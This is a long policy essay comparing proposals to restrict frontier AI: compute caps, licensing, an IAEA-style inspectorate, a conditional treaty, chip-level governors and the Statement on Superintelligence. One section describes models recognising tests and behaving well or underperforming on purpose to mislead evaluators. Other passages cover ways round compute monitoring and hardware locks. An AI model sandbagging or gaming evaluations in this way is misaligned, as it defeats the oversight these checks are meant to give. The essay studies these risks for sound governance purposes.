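The plan's training threshold is ten times higher than the one in Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty from a year earlier. Crossing it would require a licence application, whereas the treaty would have banned AI systems above its threshold. DeepSeek-R1 would not need a training licence under the plan, although MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to train it again. But the four prohibitions also apply below the thresholds, so it would be illegal for R1 to play a major role in building another model.

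The compute threshold is much stricter, equal to the theoretical output of about a hundred H100 chips. In practice, a data centre at the threshold would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the regulator would know about facilities long before they were big enough to train a frontier model quickly.

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Miotti described another limit, on the total computing power of any single data centre. He called it "pretty high" but gave no figure. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors estimate how long a country would need to build a bomb if it broke the rules. If the largest legal data centre held 10,000 H100s, it would need about eight years at realistic speeds to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. To finish sooner, a developer would have to smuggle in more chips, and other countries would have time to notice. It could instead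 spread the run over many data centres, but Miotti thinks slow connections would make this inefficient and a good monitoring system would catch it.

Better algorithms would shorten those eight years. If a new method reached the same capability with a tenth of the computation, the illegal run would take less than ten months. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, because monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop people from improving algorithms.

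Miotti answers that the plan doesn't rely on computation alone. The remote-worker test should catch a small but very capable model, and the self-improvement rule stops AI from discovering better methods. But the rule doesn't stop human researchers, who could keep publishing more efficient methods for all twenty years. The regulator would then have to keep lowering its thresholds or trust a test that nobody has yet perfected. MIRI's later draft treaty addresses this by restricting the research itself.

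Another reader worried that the plan leaves emergency shutdowns to cloud providers and developers, who might hesitate to switch off a model because it would cost them money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if it used the switch needlessly. ControlAI's briefs would partly meet this concern by creating a board that can order a shutdown and revise the thresholds. In Britain the regulator would be the AI Security Institute, now an advisory body. For the United States, ControlAI proposes an independent agency, with commissioners from both parties, that could charge fees to the companies it regulates.

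### An inspectorate and a shared laboratory

National licences would do little to constrain developers in countries that don't issue them. Phase 1 therefore adds an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The commission would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each country's licensing system enforces the safety conditions. Countries could also monitor one another. Miotti would start with ordinary inspections and later add chips that can verify that a training run has a valid licence.

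Some people would see this as authoritarian control over technology. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and few people object. He also argued that waiting would lead to more surveillance. Governments can watch a few large data centres without intruding on anyone's private life, but if dangerous AI were already running in millions of homes, they would have to watch the homes. For the same reason, he thinks companies can't be allowed to release the weights of sufficiently powerful models.

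The plan also offers countries a reason to join. A Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would do more advanced work than private companies could legally do, under security fit for military secrets, and share the results with member states once it had proved them safe. GUARD resembles the international laboratory that Miotti helped design in 2023 and shares some of its problems. A system that designs medicines could also design pathogens, so Miotti accepts that GUARD might release some results only to governments, or not at all. This makes the benefits less certain for a country like Nigeria, the interviewer's example, which would give up some freedom to develop AI to receive them.

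Giftson also thought the incentives were too weak and the licensing system was unfair to some countries or firms. Even with his own additions, including oversight that starts when chips are made, he didn't think the plan could guarantee twenty years without superintelligence.

The incentives matter most for China, where the plan is a poor fit. It calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. Local officials may also protect a successful company from the central government. During the air-pollution campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent. Its regulators aren't independent of the Party either, but they work alongside IAEA inspectors,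 and by most accounts this has worked well. An AI treaty could likewise require competent regulators and outside inspection instead of political independence.

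## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: stop once loss of control is near

In November 2024, Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed in TIME that countries sign a treaty right away but stop training only when loss of control was near. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. ControlAI's rules, published a month earlier in *A Narrow Path*, would instead apply from the day they became law, whether or not anyone had found a dangerous AI system. Barten thought many people would reject an immediate global pause because AGI might still be a long way off. But he wanted the rules to be ready because one breakthrough could also bring AGI within a few months' training.

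The Conditional AI Safety Treaty builds on if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes their basic form: if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays its work until they are. By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published voluntary policies along these lines. But a company can rewrite its own policy when a rival gets close. The treaty would make the commitment an obligation between states, so the rival would have to stop too.

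### From an audit to a halt

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten set out the treaty's details in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025). The treaty would need the United States and China to join, and it would ideally cover military and government models as well as commercial ones. It starts with a compute threshold, but the paper gives no figure. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the number and decide how to count the computation. Their choice would matter a great deal, because the thresholds in existing laws and proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred-thousand-fold difference.

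A developer above the threshold would have to open its models to public evaluators at intervals during training. With full access, these evaluators could inspect a model's weights and internal activity, and train it further to look for abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Accredited private firms could check whether the weights could be stolen and whether the company handles risk competently. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar when they visit a plant, read its procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to safety. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each uses.

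If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development stops. The risk may come from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use, so the paper's treaty covers more risks than the one in Barten's TIME article. But the paper requires a pause only for the model that failed, while under the article's version every signatory would have to halt "any potentially unsafe training" within its borders. Suppose an American model fails in March, when a Chinese company is three months behind with a similar one. Both would have to stop in March under the article's version, but under the paper's, the Chinese company could continue until its own audit and perhaps overtake the American company in the meantime.

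It also isn't clear who would settle a disagreement between institutes. Secrecy may keep an institute from examining foreign models closely, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results, and the paper has no rule for what happens if they don't. Barten's article lists China among the countries with a safety institute, but according to the paper, China has no official one, only five institutions that together do similar work. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), an episode of the London Futurists podcast, Barten said that people who like the idea still disagree over whether a central agency should decide instead.

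The acceptable level of risk is also unsettled. Barten suggested allowing general AI if its developer could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, which he described as the limit for nuclear reactors. The paper cites an American target of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is five times higher. Neither limit looks low enough for general AI, which could threaten everyone alive in a way that a damaged reactor core doesn't. If a hundred models each ran for 25 years at Barten's limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 5 per cent. At the American target, it would be about 22 per cent.

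Neither text sets an end date for a halt or lists conditions for lifting it. On the podcast, Barten said the pause would apply if a model came too close to a serious threat and alignment had "not been conclusively solved". A developer would presumably have to change its model and then convince the institutes. If "conclusively" is taken literally, a halt could last for decades, during which the treaty would work much like a prohibition.

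### What it took from earlier proposals

About two thirds of the paper reviews other people's plans, and most of the treaty's parts come from them. Nearly all the plans use training computation to identify the models that need attention, and those for international agreements generally set lower limits than national laws do. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP and President Biden's executive order used 10²⁶, while Tolga Bilge's draft treaty starts at 10²³ and a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴. Most of the drafters expect to revise their limits as algorithms improve, at intervals ranging from a couple of months to a year. Scholefield and her co-authors kept the threshold, but crossing it would trigger an audit, whereas crossing Miotti and Wasil's cap would be illegal.

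Several plans add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may train models. Bilge's plan adds another, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above which nobody may. The Observatory's treaty has neither threshold and explicitly rules out an exemption for an international laboratory. This avoids the main weakness of Miotti's consortium, which would have kept building more powerful AI while everyone else was barred from doing so.

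The review also covers researchers who think a treaty is out of reach for now and favour voluntary standards. Some who do want a treaty recommend a framework convention, a broad treaty that leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN's climate convention does. The paper argues for a treaty over voluntary standards because the risks are severe and cross borders. It cites research finding that treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and include means of enforcement, and it describes trade and shared benefits as the most promising ways to attract members. Yet its list of provisions includes neither of these incentives, nor any penalty for a state that ignores the institutes' findings.

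### Why a sceptic might sign

Barten argues for the condition mainly because it lets people sign without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A government that thinks AI will never escape control expects the condition never to apply, so it expects to give up very little. Karnofsky says much the same about if-then commitments in general. People who think the danger is imminent would expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it remote would expect little more than some testing. Barten himself supports PauseAI's work, but he said that if he were king of the world he would have a hard time ordering a pause in 2025, because AI probably wasn't dangerous enough yet and the economic benefits were large.

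Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose ten more years of general AI are worth 100 units to a country, and losing control would do it 10,000 units of harm. A ban, or a halt after an alarm, would forfeit all 100 units, while audits would use up 1. The tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous systems and raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of safe ones. The sceptic puts the chance of a dangerous system at 1 in 1,000, and the believer at 1 in 5.

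Without a treaty, the sceptic expects to lose 10 units (0.001 × 10,000). With the conditional treaty, it expects to lose about 5, made up of 1 from audits, about 2 from false alarms and 2 from dangerous systems that the tests miss. The believer's expected loss falls from 2,000 to 419, of which 400 comes from missed systems.

| Expected loss | No treaty | Conditional treaty | Ban now |
|---|---|---|---|
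| Sceptic (1 in 1,000) | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Believer (1 in 5) | 2,000 | 419 | 100 |

Both states prefer the conditional treaty to no treaty, but only the sceptic prefers it to a ban. The believer would prefer it to a ban only if the tests caught more than about 96 per cent of dangerous systems. The sceptic would rather have no treaty if false alarms rose above about 7 per cent. These numbers don't support Barten's claim that sceptics have no rational reason to refuse, because a state that puts the danger at zero would lose 3 units on audits and false alarms and gain nothing.

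The treaty's second attraction is that rivals who had signed it would not have to begin negotiating a joint halt during an emergency. They would at least have agreed already on who judges the danger and what happens as a result.

Whether a state signs depends on what it would give up as well as on how dangerous it believes AI to be. Barten, posting as Otto (2025), announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. A reader replied that dominant players are reluctant to give up an advantage, as the struggle to get large polluters to cut carbon had shown. This is a difficulty for the conditional treaty, because the leading country would give up almost nothing for years and then have to stop just when it had the most powerful AI in the world. Another reader, commenting on LessWrong under *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, described the plan as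 "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

### Halting on evidence or halting now

Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities, so limits must take effect before anyone trains such a system. Once one exists, stopping further training isn't enough, because the danger may come from running it. Governments would also have to control what people run on their chips, which is far more intrusive. If the system could automate AI research, it might also find methods that get around the limits by needing less hardware. The longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find and the more likely it is that some state will have built a secret facility.

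The Observatory's text would pause the development of a dangerous model, but it doesn't require anyone to delete the model or stop running it inside the company.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of MIRI explain why tests might miss the moment when loss of control is near. A test can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't. On a benchmark for exploiting a common kind of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5 per cent of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71 per cent at the first attempt and in all of them after several. An institute that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

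Evaluators hope to get early warning of dangerous abilities by looking for milder ones that appear first. If they test every three months, they have time to act when the milder abilities appear six months ahead, but if the gap is only two months, a model could pass one audit and be dangerous by the next. Barnett and Thiergart add that the milder and the dangerous ability might appear together, for instance because one improvement in method produces both.

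A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave well for the test, or do badly on purpose so that evaluators underrate its abilities. Evaluators can counter deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the skill in question, which tends to bring out whatever it was holding back. But this training requires examples, and nobody has examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Some evaluators instead give the model a chance to do harm while apparently unobserved. A model that does harm is clearly misaligned, but one that doesn't may have recognised the test.

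The advocates' best reply is to trigger the halt early. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near. He also points out that most tests are easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to talk a novice through making a weapon. Luca Righetti, whom the Observatory's paper cites, agrees that failing such a test is good evidence that a model is safe, though passing it needn't mean the model is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart deny that failure is good evidence of safety, and the GPT-4 Turbo result supports them, at least when the examiners haven't tried hard. The treaty's auditors would have better access than most examiners, and they would test during training, when there is still time to stop. A later halt would also give alignment researchers more capable models to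 study.

The treaty would work much better if AI progress were gradual. Barten told the podcast he hoped it would be, because people would then see the danger growing and become more cautious. He conceded that rapid progress would be "quite dangerous".

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest recent trial of such audits, though it measured the pace of research, not whether a model could escape control. METR detected that progress had sped up, but published about thirteen months after the change began. Regular audits during training should be quicker, but whether they would be quick enough depends on how soon the next model arrives.

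People may also see the evidence and continue developing AI anyway. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI shows apparently deceptive behaviour or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. An advocate of the treaty could fairly answer that these would have been poor conditions, because a chatbot that lies isn't necessarily close to escaping control. But anyone who wants to continue development can say the same about the next condition. A treaty would need its tests and passing scores in writing before the results came in, and the Observatory leaves both to the institutes.

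The proposal also leaves open what happens when the institutes can't tell whether a model's risk is acceptable. The paper says they "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. Many models would meet neither condition. Britain's institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), offers a rule for these cases. Developers would have to state the assumptions behind their tests, and development would halt if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the developers couldn't justify the assumptions.

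That rule would close the gap and is probably the safest reading of the treaty. But if MIRI's researchers are right about the limits of testing, few developers of powerful models could satisfy it, and halts would become common. The sceptic in the example would see nearly all of them as false alarms and would prefer no treaty.

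## Keep the Future Human: Anthony Aguirre's limits on computation and autonomy

Under the conditional treaty, a halt begins only after a test finds a model dangerous. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed limits that would take effect before any such finding and that a regulator could check by counting computation. Aguirre published a much longer version, *Keep the Future Human*, in March 2025. He is introduced as the Future of Life Institute's executive director in its podcast episode about the essay, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025). The essay gives his own views, which he calls compatible with the institute's.

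### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the most acute dangers come from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. A system is highly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is highly general if it handles many kinds of task, including ones nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is highly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks.

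The protein model AlphaFold has only high intelligence. GPT-4 has only generality, because Aguirre doesn't rate it as an expert. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays many different games, has both. He calls a system with autonomy, generality and intelligence full AGI, and in 2025 he described it as still to come. The Claude agents that lead a quarter of Anthropic's research look like a candidate, since the same models work in many other fields. People still supervise them, but Aguirre's definition also covers systems that could easily work without supervision.

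The test is based on the idea that people keep some control over a system that lacks one of the three. A self-driving car can't switch to writing software, and a passive model does nothing until someone prompts it. A system with all three could replace a person in almost any intellectual job, including AI research, so it could design a system better than itself.

Aguirre doesn't think perfect obedience would solve the problem. He imagines a chief executive whose whole staff works at a hundred times her speed. They might follow every order, but she couldn't tell how they had done it, and before long she would be approving whatever they proposed. Rivals would also see a country that controlled such a system as a mortal threat, and would have every reason to steal or destroy the system. His later essay *Control Inversion*, promoted on the *Keep the Future Human* campaign site, argues that superintelligent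 agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

Aguirre admits that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. A program that repeatedly calls the model and feeds each answer into the next request is often enough to make it one.

### Counting computation and capping it

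Under the first of his four measures, a standards body, such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, would specify how to count the computation used to train and run a model. Developers would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At first, they would submit good-faith quarterly estimates. Eventually, each output would carry a cryptographic certificate of the computation totals.

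The second measure sets two hard caps, 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model (inference). Governments could adjust both caps. A developer that stayed at or below a tenth of both could avoid the strictest liability rules.

| What applies | Total computation | Running speed | H100 chips at that speed | Time for those chips to reach the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 1,000 | about 9½ months |
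| Highest possible limit for lighter liability based on size | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10,000 | about 9½ months |
| Hard cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 100,000 | about 9½ months |

The chip counts assume that an H100 runs at its theoretical speed, and the times assume 40 per cent of that speed. A developer would need about a million H100s to reach the cap in a month. Aguirre equates the reporting speed with 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, which he prices at about $5 million. At that price, the hardware for the running cap would cost around $500 million.

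Besides a model's own training run, the total includes every other computation that could have changed an output, such as preparing the data and training any other model that supplied some of it. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it to write the training data for a second one, which takes 3 × 10²⁶. The first model's computation counts toward the second's total, which reaches 1.1 × 10²⁷, so the second model would be illegal. On a strict reading, the same would happen if the first model had written the second one's training code. The accounting rule would therefore restrain recursive self-improvement, because each generation's total would include the computation used for earlier generations.

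But the count stops wherever a person has made "a significant change" to the input, and the definition doesn't specify what makes a change significant. An engineer who rewrites a few lines of the model's code might reset the inherited total to zero. The Beijing scientists' phrase about human "approval and assistance" has the same problem.

### Why running a model needs its own cap

A limit on training restricts how capable a single model can be, but its owner can still run as many copies as its chips allow. Aguirre argues that many expert-level systems running fast and in parallel, and sharing what they learn far more efficiently than people do, would probably amount to a superintelligence. A company could set all of them to work on AI research. He also thinks people can't stay meaningfully involved in a system that operates much faster than they do.

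Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to keep up with human thought. In 2024 he suggested limiting a neural network to 10¹⁶, so a very large model would have run at roughly human pace. His March 2025 cap is 10,000 times higher, though it applies to a whole system of connected models. Given his estimate, it would permit between 10,000 and 100,000 copies of GPT-4, each thinking about as fast as a person and working around the clock. If the copies were good researchers, that would be far more than enough to start the feedback loop, so the cap seems to be the weakest number in the plan.

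The cap on total computation partly makes up for this, because the total includes running the model as well as training it. A connected group of copies working at the maximum speed would use 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, even if training had used none. If training had used nine tenths of the allowance, the copies would reach the cap in less than twelve days. In either case, they would then have to stop until a person made a significant change. The rule would hardly restrict an ordinary chatbot, because its answer to one customer doesn't affect its answer to the next.

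A company could also run several groups, each below the speed limit, and have employees carry the results between them. That would keep the research closer to human speed, which is presumably what Aguirre wants.

### Locks in the chips

Aguirre would rather have AI chips enforce the limits than have inspectors trust a company's own logs. Many phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software and makes a stolen phone useless. AI chips could work similarly, with a secret key inside each chip that signs its messages to a "governor". The governor would by default be the company that sold the chip, but a regulator could take the role, or several governors could share it.

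The governor would license a small amount of computation at a time. When the chip had used it up, it would request more and stop unless it received a signed reply, so the governor could switch a model off by not replying. Each chip could also carry a list of the chips it may connect to, which would keep an owner from joining legal clusters into an illegal one. The governor would locate a chip by timing its reply to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. The hardware could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation that went into a model.

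The chip would report how much it computes, but its governor would have no direct access to the data or the model. Aguirre says current chips have the features needed for a first version, though a robust one would require new designs. IBM and Intel already sell processors with capabilities that they unlock remotely. Few companies would have to cooperate, because ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of the chips. In his example, the United States would introduce the controls within about a year. An international agency would later receive the reports directly and could refuse to allow further computation.

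The comparison with phones makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is. A phone lock mostly has to stop thieves, while these locks would have to withstand governments with laboratories, years to work and thousands of chips to take apart. Older chips without the new features would also stay in use for some time. Even so, anyone cheating would have to break the locks on a great many chips to gain much, and each attempt would raise the risk of discovery.

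Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He concedes that within a country the system would look much like nationalising computation, but argues that this is far safer than a government merging with the AI companies and taking over the most powerful AI.

### Liability as a way to prohibit AGI

The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it probably won't stop an AGI powerful enough to cause enormous harm. For AGI, he would ultimately rely on safety regulation. But regulation is slow (the European Union's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed), so he would start with liability, which legislators could clarify without first writing detailed technical standards.

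Companies already pay for harm when somebody can prove they were at fault. With AI, fault is hard to trace because many firms contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. The third measure would therefore impose strict liability on those who build or host systems with all three dangerous properties, making them pay for any harm the systems cause, however careful they had been. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would be crimes.

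Developers would avoid all this if they could show that a system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable. They would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor, or just credible computation figures if the system was small. A self-driving car would be subject only to the rules that apply today. Aguirre expects companies not to build AGI until they can make it safe, so no law would have to ban it.

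Liability ought to work fairly well against harms that a company could afford to pay for, but badly against the catastrophes that worry Aguirre most. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would therefore go ahead for a profit of $20 billion. If everyone died, nobody could sue. Prison for executives strengthens the deterrent, but only where a court could find gross negligence or worse. Judges could also order a halt before any harm occurred, which is probably more useful against catastrophes.

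The exemption for small systems is a more surprising gap. It could reach as high as 10²⁶ FLOP, several times the computation used to train GPT-4, and would apply even to a model that was autonomous, general and expert. As methods improve, more of the systems Aguirre fears would qualify for it.

Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale harm in the long run. His fourth measure is a licensing system with five tiers. A system that is weak in all three properties would face no requirements. A system strong in one might need a safety case before release, depending on its risk and use. If a system is strong in two, its developer would have to register before training, and would need a safety case and independent audits before release. A system strong in all three would need approval before training, and then a guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm and an off-switch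 that nobody could remove. Anything above either cap would be illegal to train or release until countries agreed to lift the cap.

The fourth tier would in practice ban AGI for now, because nobody can give the required guarantee for a large language model, although the rules would allow a developer who could give it to get a licence.

### What he would build instead

Aguirre wants companies to invest in "Tool AI", which stays under human control and lacks at least one of the three properties. People would make the important decisions. If a system acted alone, its developer would have to estimate how likely it was to exceed its limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do for aircraft. He hopes AI will eventually help write mathematical proofs that, for example, a system's off-switch works, though so far this is possible only for short programs and simple properties.

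Several tools could also work together. A general model of roughly human ability might pass a question to a specialised chemistry model, send the result to ordinary software for checking and report to a scientist, all in human-readable messages. The combination might be both general and expert without any single opaque part being both. Aguirre takes this idea from researchers such as Eric Drexler. This approach usually needs more engineering than training one giant model, so the caps would encourage it by removing the easier option. Aguirre also warned in 2024 that enough well-made models, connected carelessly, could have all the dangers of a single giant one.

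Aguirre wants the American government to fund chip security, software that can be proved secure and AI for scientific research, much as it funded the Apollo programme. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so valuable scientific tools would fall far below any of his limits. He admits that cures for many diseases would take longer without AGI and considers this a real drawback. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because humanity can always build AGI later but could not undo a fatal mistake.

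### Whether the training cap would still bind

Aguirre says that, as of March 2025, no one had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train an AI system. That amount is about fifty times the estimate for GPT-4, which comes from outsiders but roughly matches leaked figures. Totals for newer models are no easier to establish.

Aguirre writes that the largest training run grew 100-million-fold in ten years, which is slightly more than sixfold a year. In September 2024 he put the leading systems between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same rate, they would reach the cap roughly between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2027. The largest runs of October 2026 are therefore probably close to it, and some may have passed it. Because the cap covers release as well as training, a government that adopted it now might have to take an existing product off the market. That would be much harder to get through a legislature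 than a limit nobody had reached.

Algorithmic progress weakens the cap further. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. If general models improve as quickly, 10²⁷ FLOP can already do what took about four times as much computation when he wrote, and five years after he wrote it will do what took about a hundred times as much. To hold capability steady, the agency would have to lower the cap by 2030 to 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which reporting starts today. He acknowledges that at this pace a computation limit wouldn't be useful for long.

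So the cap would probably come too late to keep AI from taking over much of AI research. It would have allowed Anthropic's current models if they were trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if they took more and the cap had blocked them, better methods would soon let developers train similar models within it. The cap could still delay superintelligence if building it takes much larger training runs than today's. MIRI's training limit is a thousand times lower, and its draft also restricts research into better methods.

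Other critics doubt the link between computation and danger. Gary Marcus and François Chollet, researchers Aguirre mentions, argue that enlarging current systems won't produce superhuman general AI. If they are right, the cap might hold back useful products while missing a dangerous system with a different design. Aguirre replied in 2024 that their arguments don't rule out combining today's methods with other known ones. This reply supports his fear of superhuman AI better than his cap, because a combined system might need much less computation.

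Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which he describes as more centralised and more reliant on outright prohibition than his own plan, but he expects it to need even more political will. Seven months later, his institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition but set no numerical limits on computation.

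## The Statement on Superintelligence, its signatories and the polls

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be developed safely and kept under control. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists feared harms ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction.

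The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets a lower bar, since it requires AI to outperform humans only at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but was bad at managing people might be superintelligent according to the release and not according to the preamble. (The release's web page now carries a date in March 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the statement on the day it appeared.)

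### Who would decide that the conditions hold

Both conditions must hold before the ban can end, but the statement doesn't say who decides whether they do.

No institution has the job of certifying what AI scientists agree on, though the Independent Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations recently set up, might try. It would have to choose whether to count researchers at the AI companies, who know the systems best but have money at stake. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate about the statement, that he would leave the decision to independent experts.

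The consensus condition also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will" be built safely, not just that it can be. On a literal reading, the ban would stay if scientists had found a safe method but expected some company to skip it to save time, so meeting the condition depends on effective regulation as well as on science.

Public buy-in is even harder to define. A referendum, a parliamentary vote and an opinion poll could give three different answers, and a superintelligence built in one country would affect people in all the others. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned, Americans ranked who should decide, putting international scientific organisations first, national agencies a close second and the companies building the technology fourth (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

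The statement doesn't propose a treaty, compute threshold, inspection agency or penalty, or say which governments should act. It doesn't mention recursive self-improvement, so a lab could presumably let AI take over its research as long as the result fell short of superintelligence. The statement also leaves out limits on computation like Aguirre's, which presumably made it easier for people who disagree about them to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI signed even though he would have written a different text.

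Some supporters read the statement as milder than the word "prohibition" suggests. Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* interprets it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. Mowshowitz added that the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own account a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. This reply was fair in October 2025, but it is weaker now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, because a cautious regulator might think the ban already covers some of this work.

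A reader of Mowshowitz's post worried instead that the statement forbids too little. He wanted it to cover AGI as well, because more hardware might be enough to turn a human-level system into a superintelligence. Another reader agreed but thought there wasn't yet enough consensus to ask for that.

### From 700 names to 71,000

The statement started with more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and passed 15,000 the same day. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 when he wrote his post, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000. Around the end of October, the text of Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gave the total as "almost 65,000", despite the title.

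Growth then nearly stopped, and by late July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 names from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The statement gained about ten times as many signatures in its first ten days or so as in the following nine months. It still has more than twice as many signatures as the institute's 2023 pause letter.

The variety of the signatories is more unusual than their number. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, whom one would expect, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry; Paolo Benanti, the Pope's AI adviser; two American evangelical leaders; and Andrew Yao, the Chinese Turing Award winner who had signed the Beijing red lines. The number of Nobel laureates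 who had signed rose from five at launch to eight by the end of October.

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement, but the companies' chief executives are not among the signatories the institute has announced. Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers but didn't expect them to sign, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The announced signatories do include two AI company executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang.

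In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a sentence from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it committed them to no specific action, whereas the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would cover what several of their companies say they are trying to build. Elon Musk signed the pause letter around the time he was founding his own AI company.

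Tegmark told reporters that he sympathised with the executives, who felt unable to stop because of pressure from competitors. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. For that purpose, a long list of famous names from left and right may be more useful than a clause about inspections. But the list doesn't show that the signatories would agree on a law. Bannon and Rice, for example, might well disagree about giving an international agency power over American companies.

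In March 2026 the institute helped coordinate a broader text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 34 principles. It repeats the two conditions for superintelligence, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). This time organisations signed, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China get ahead.

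### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

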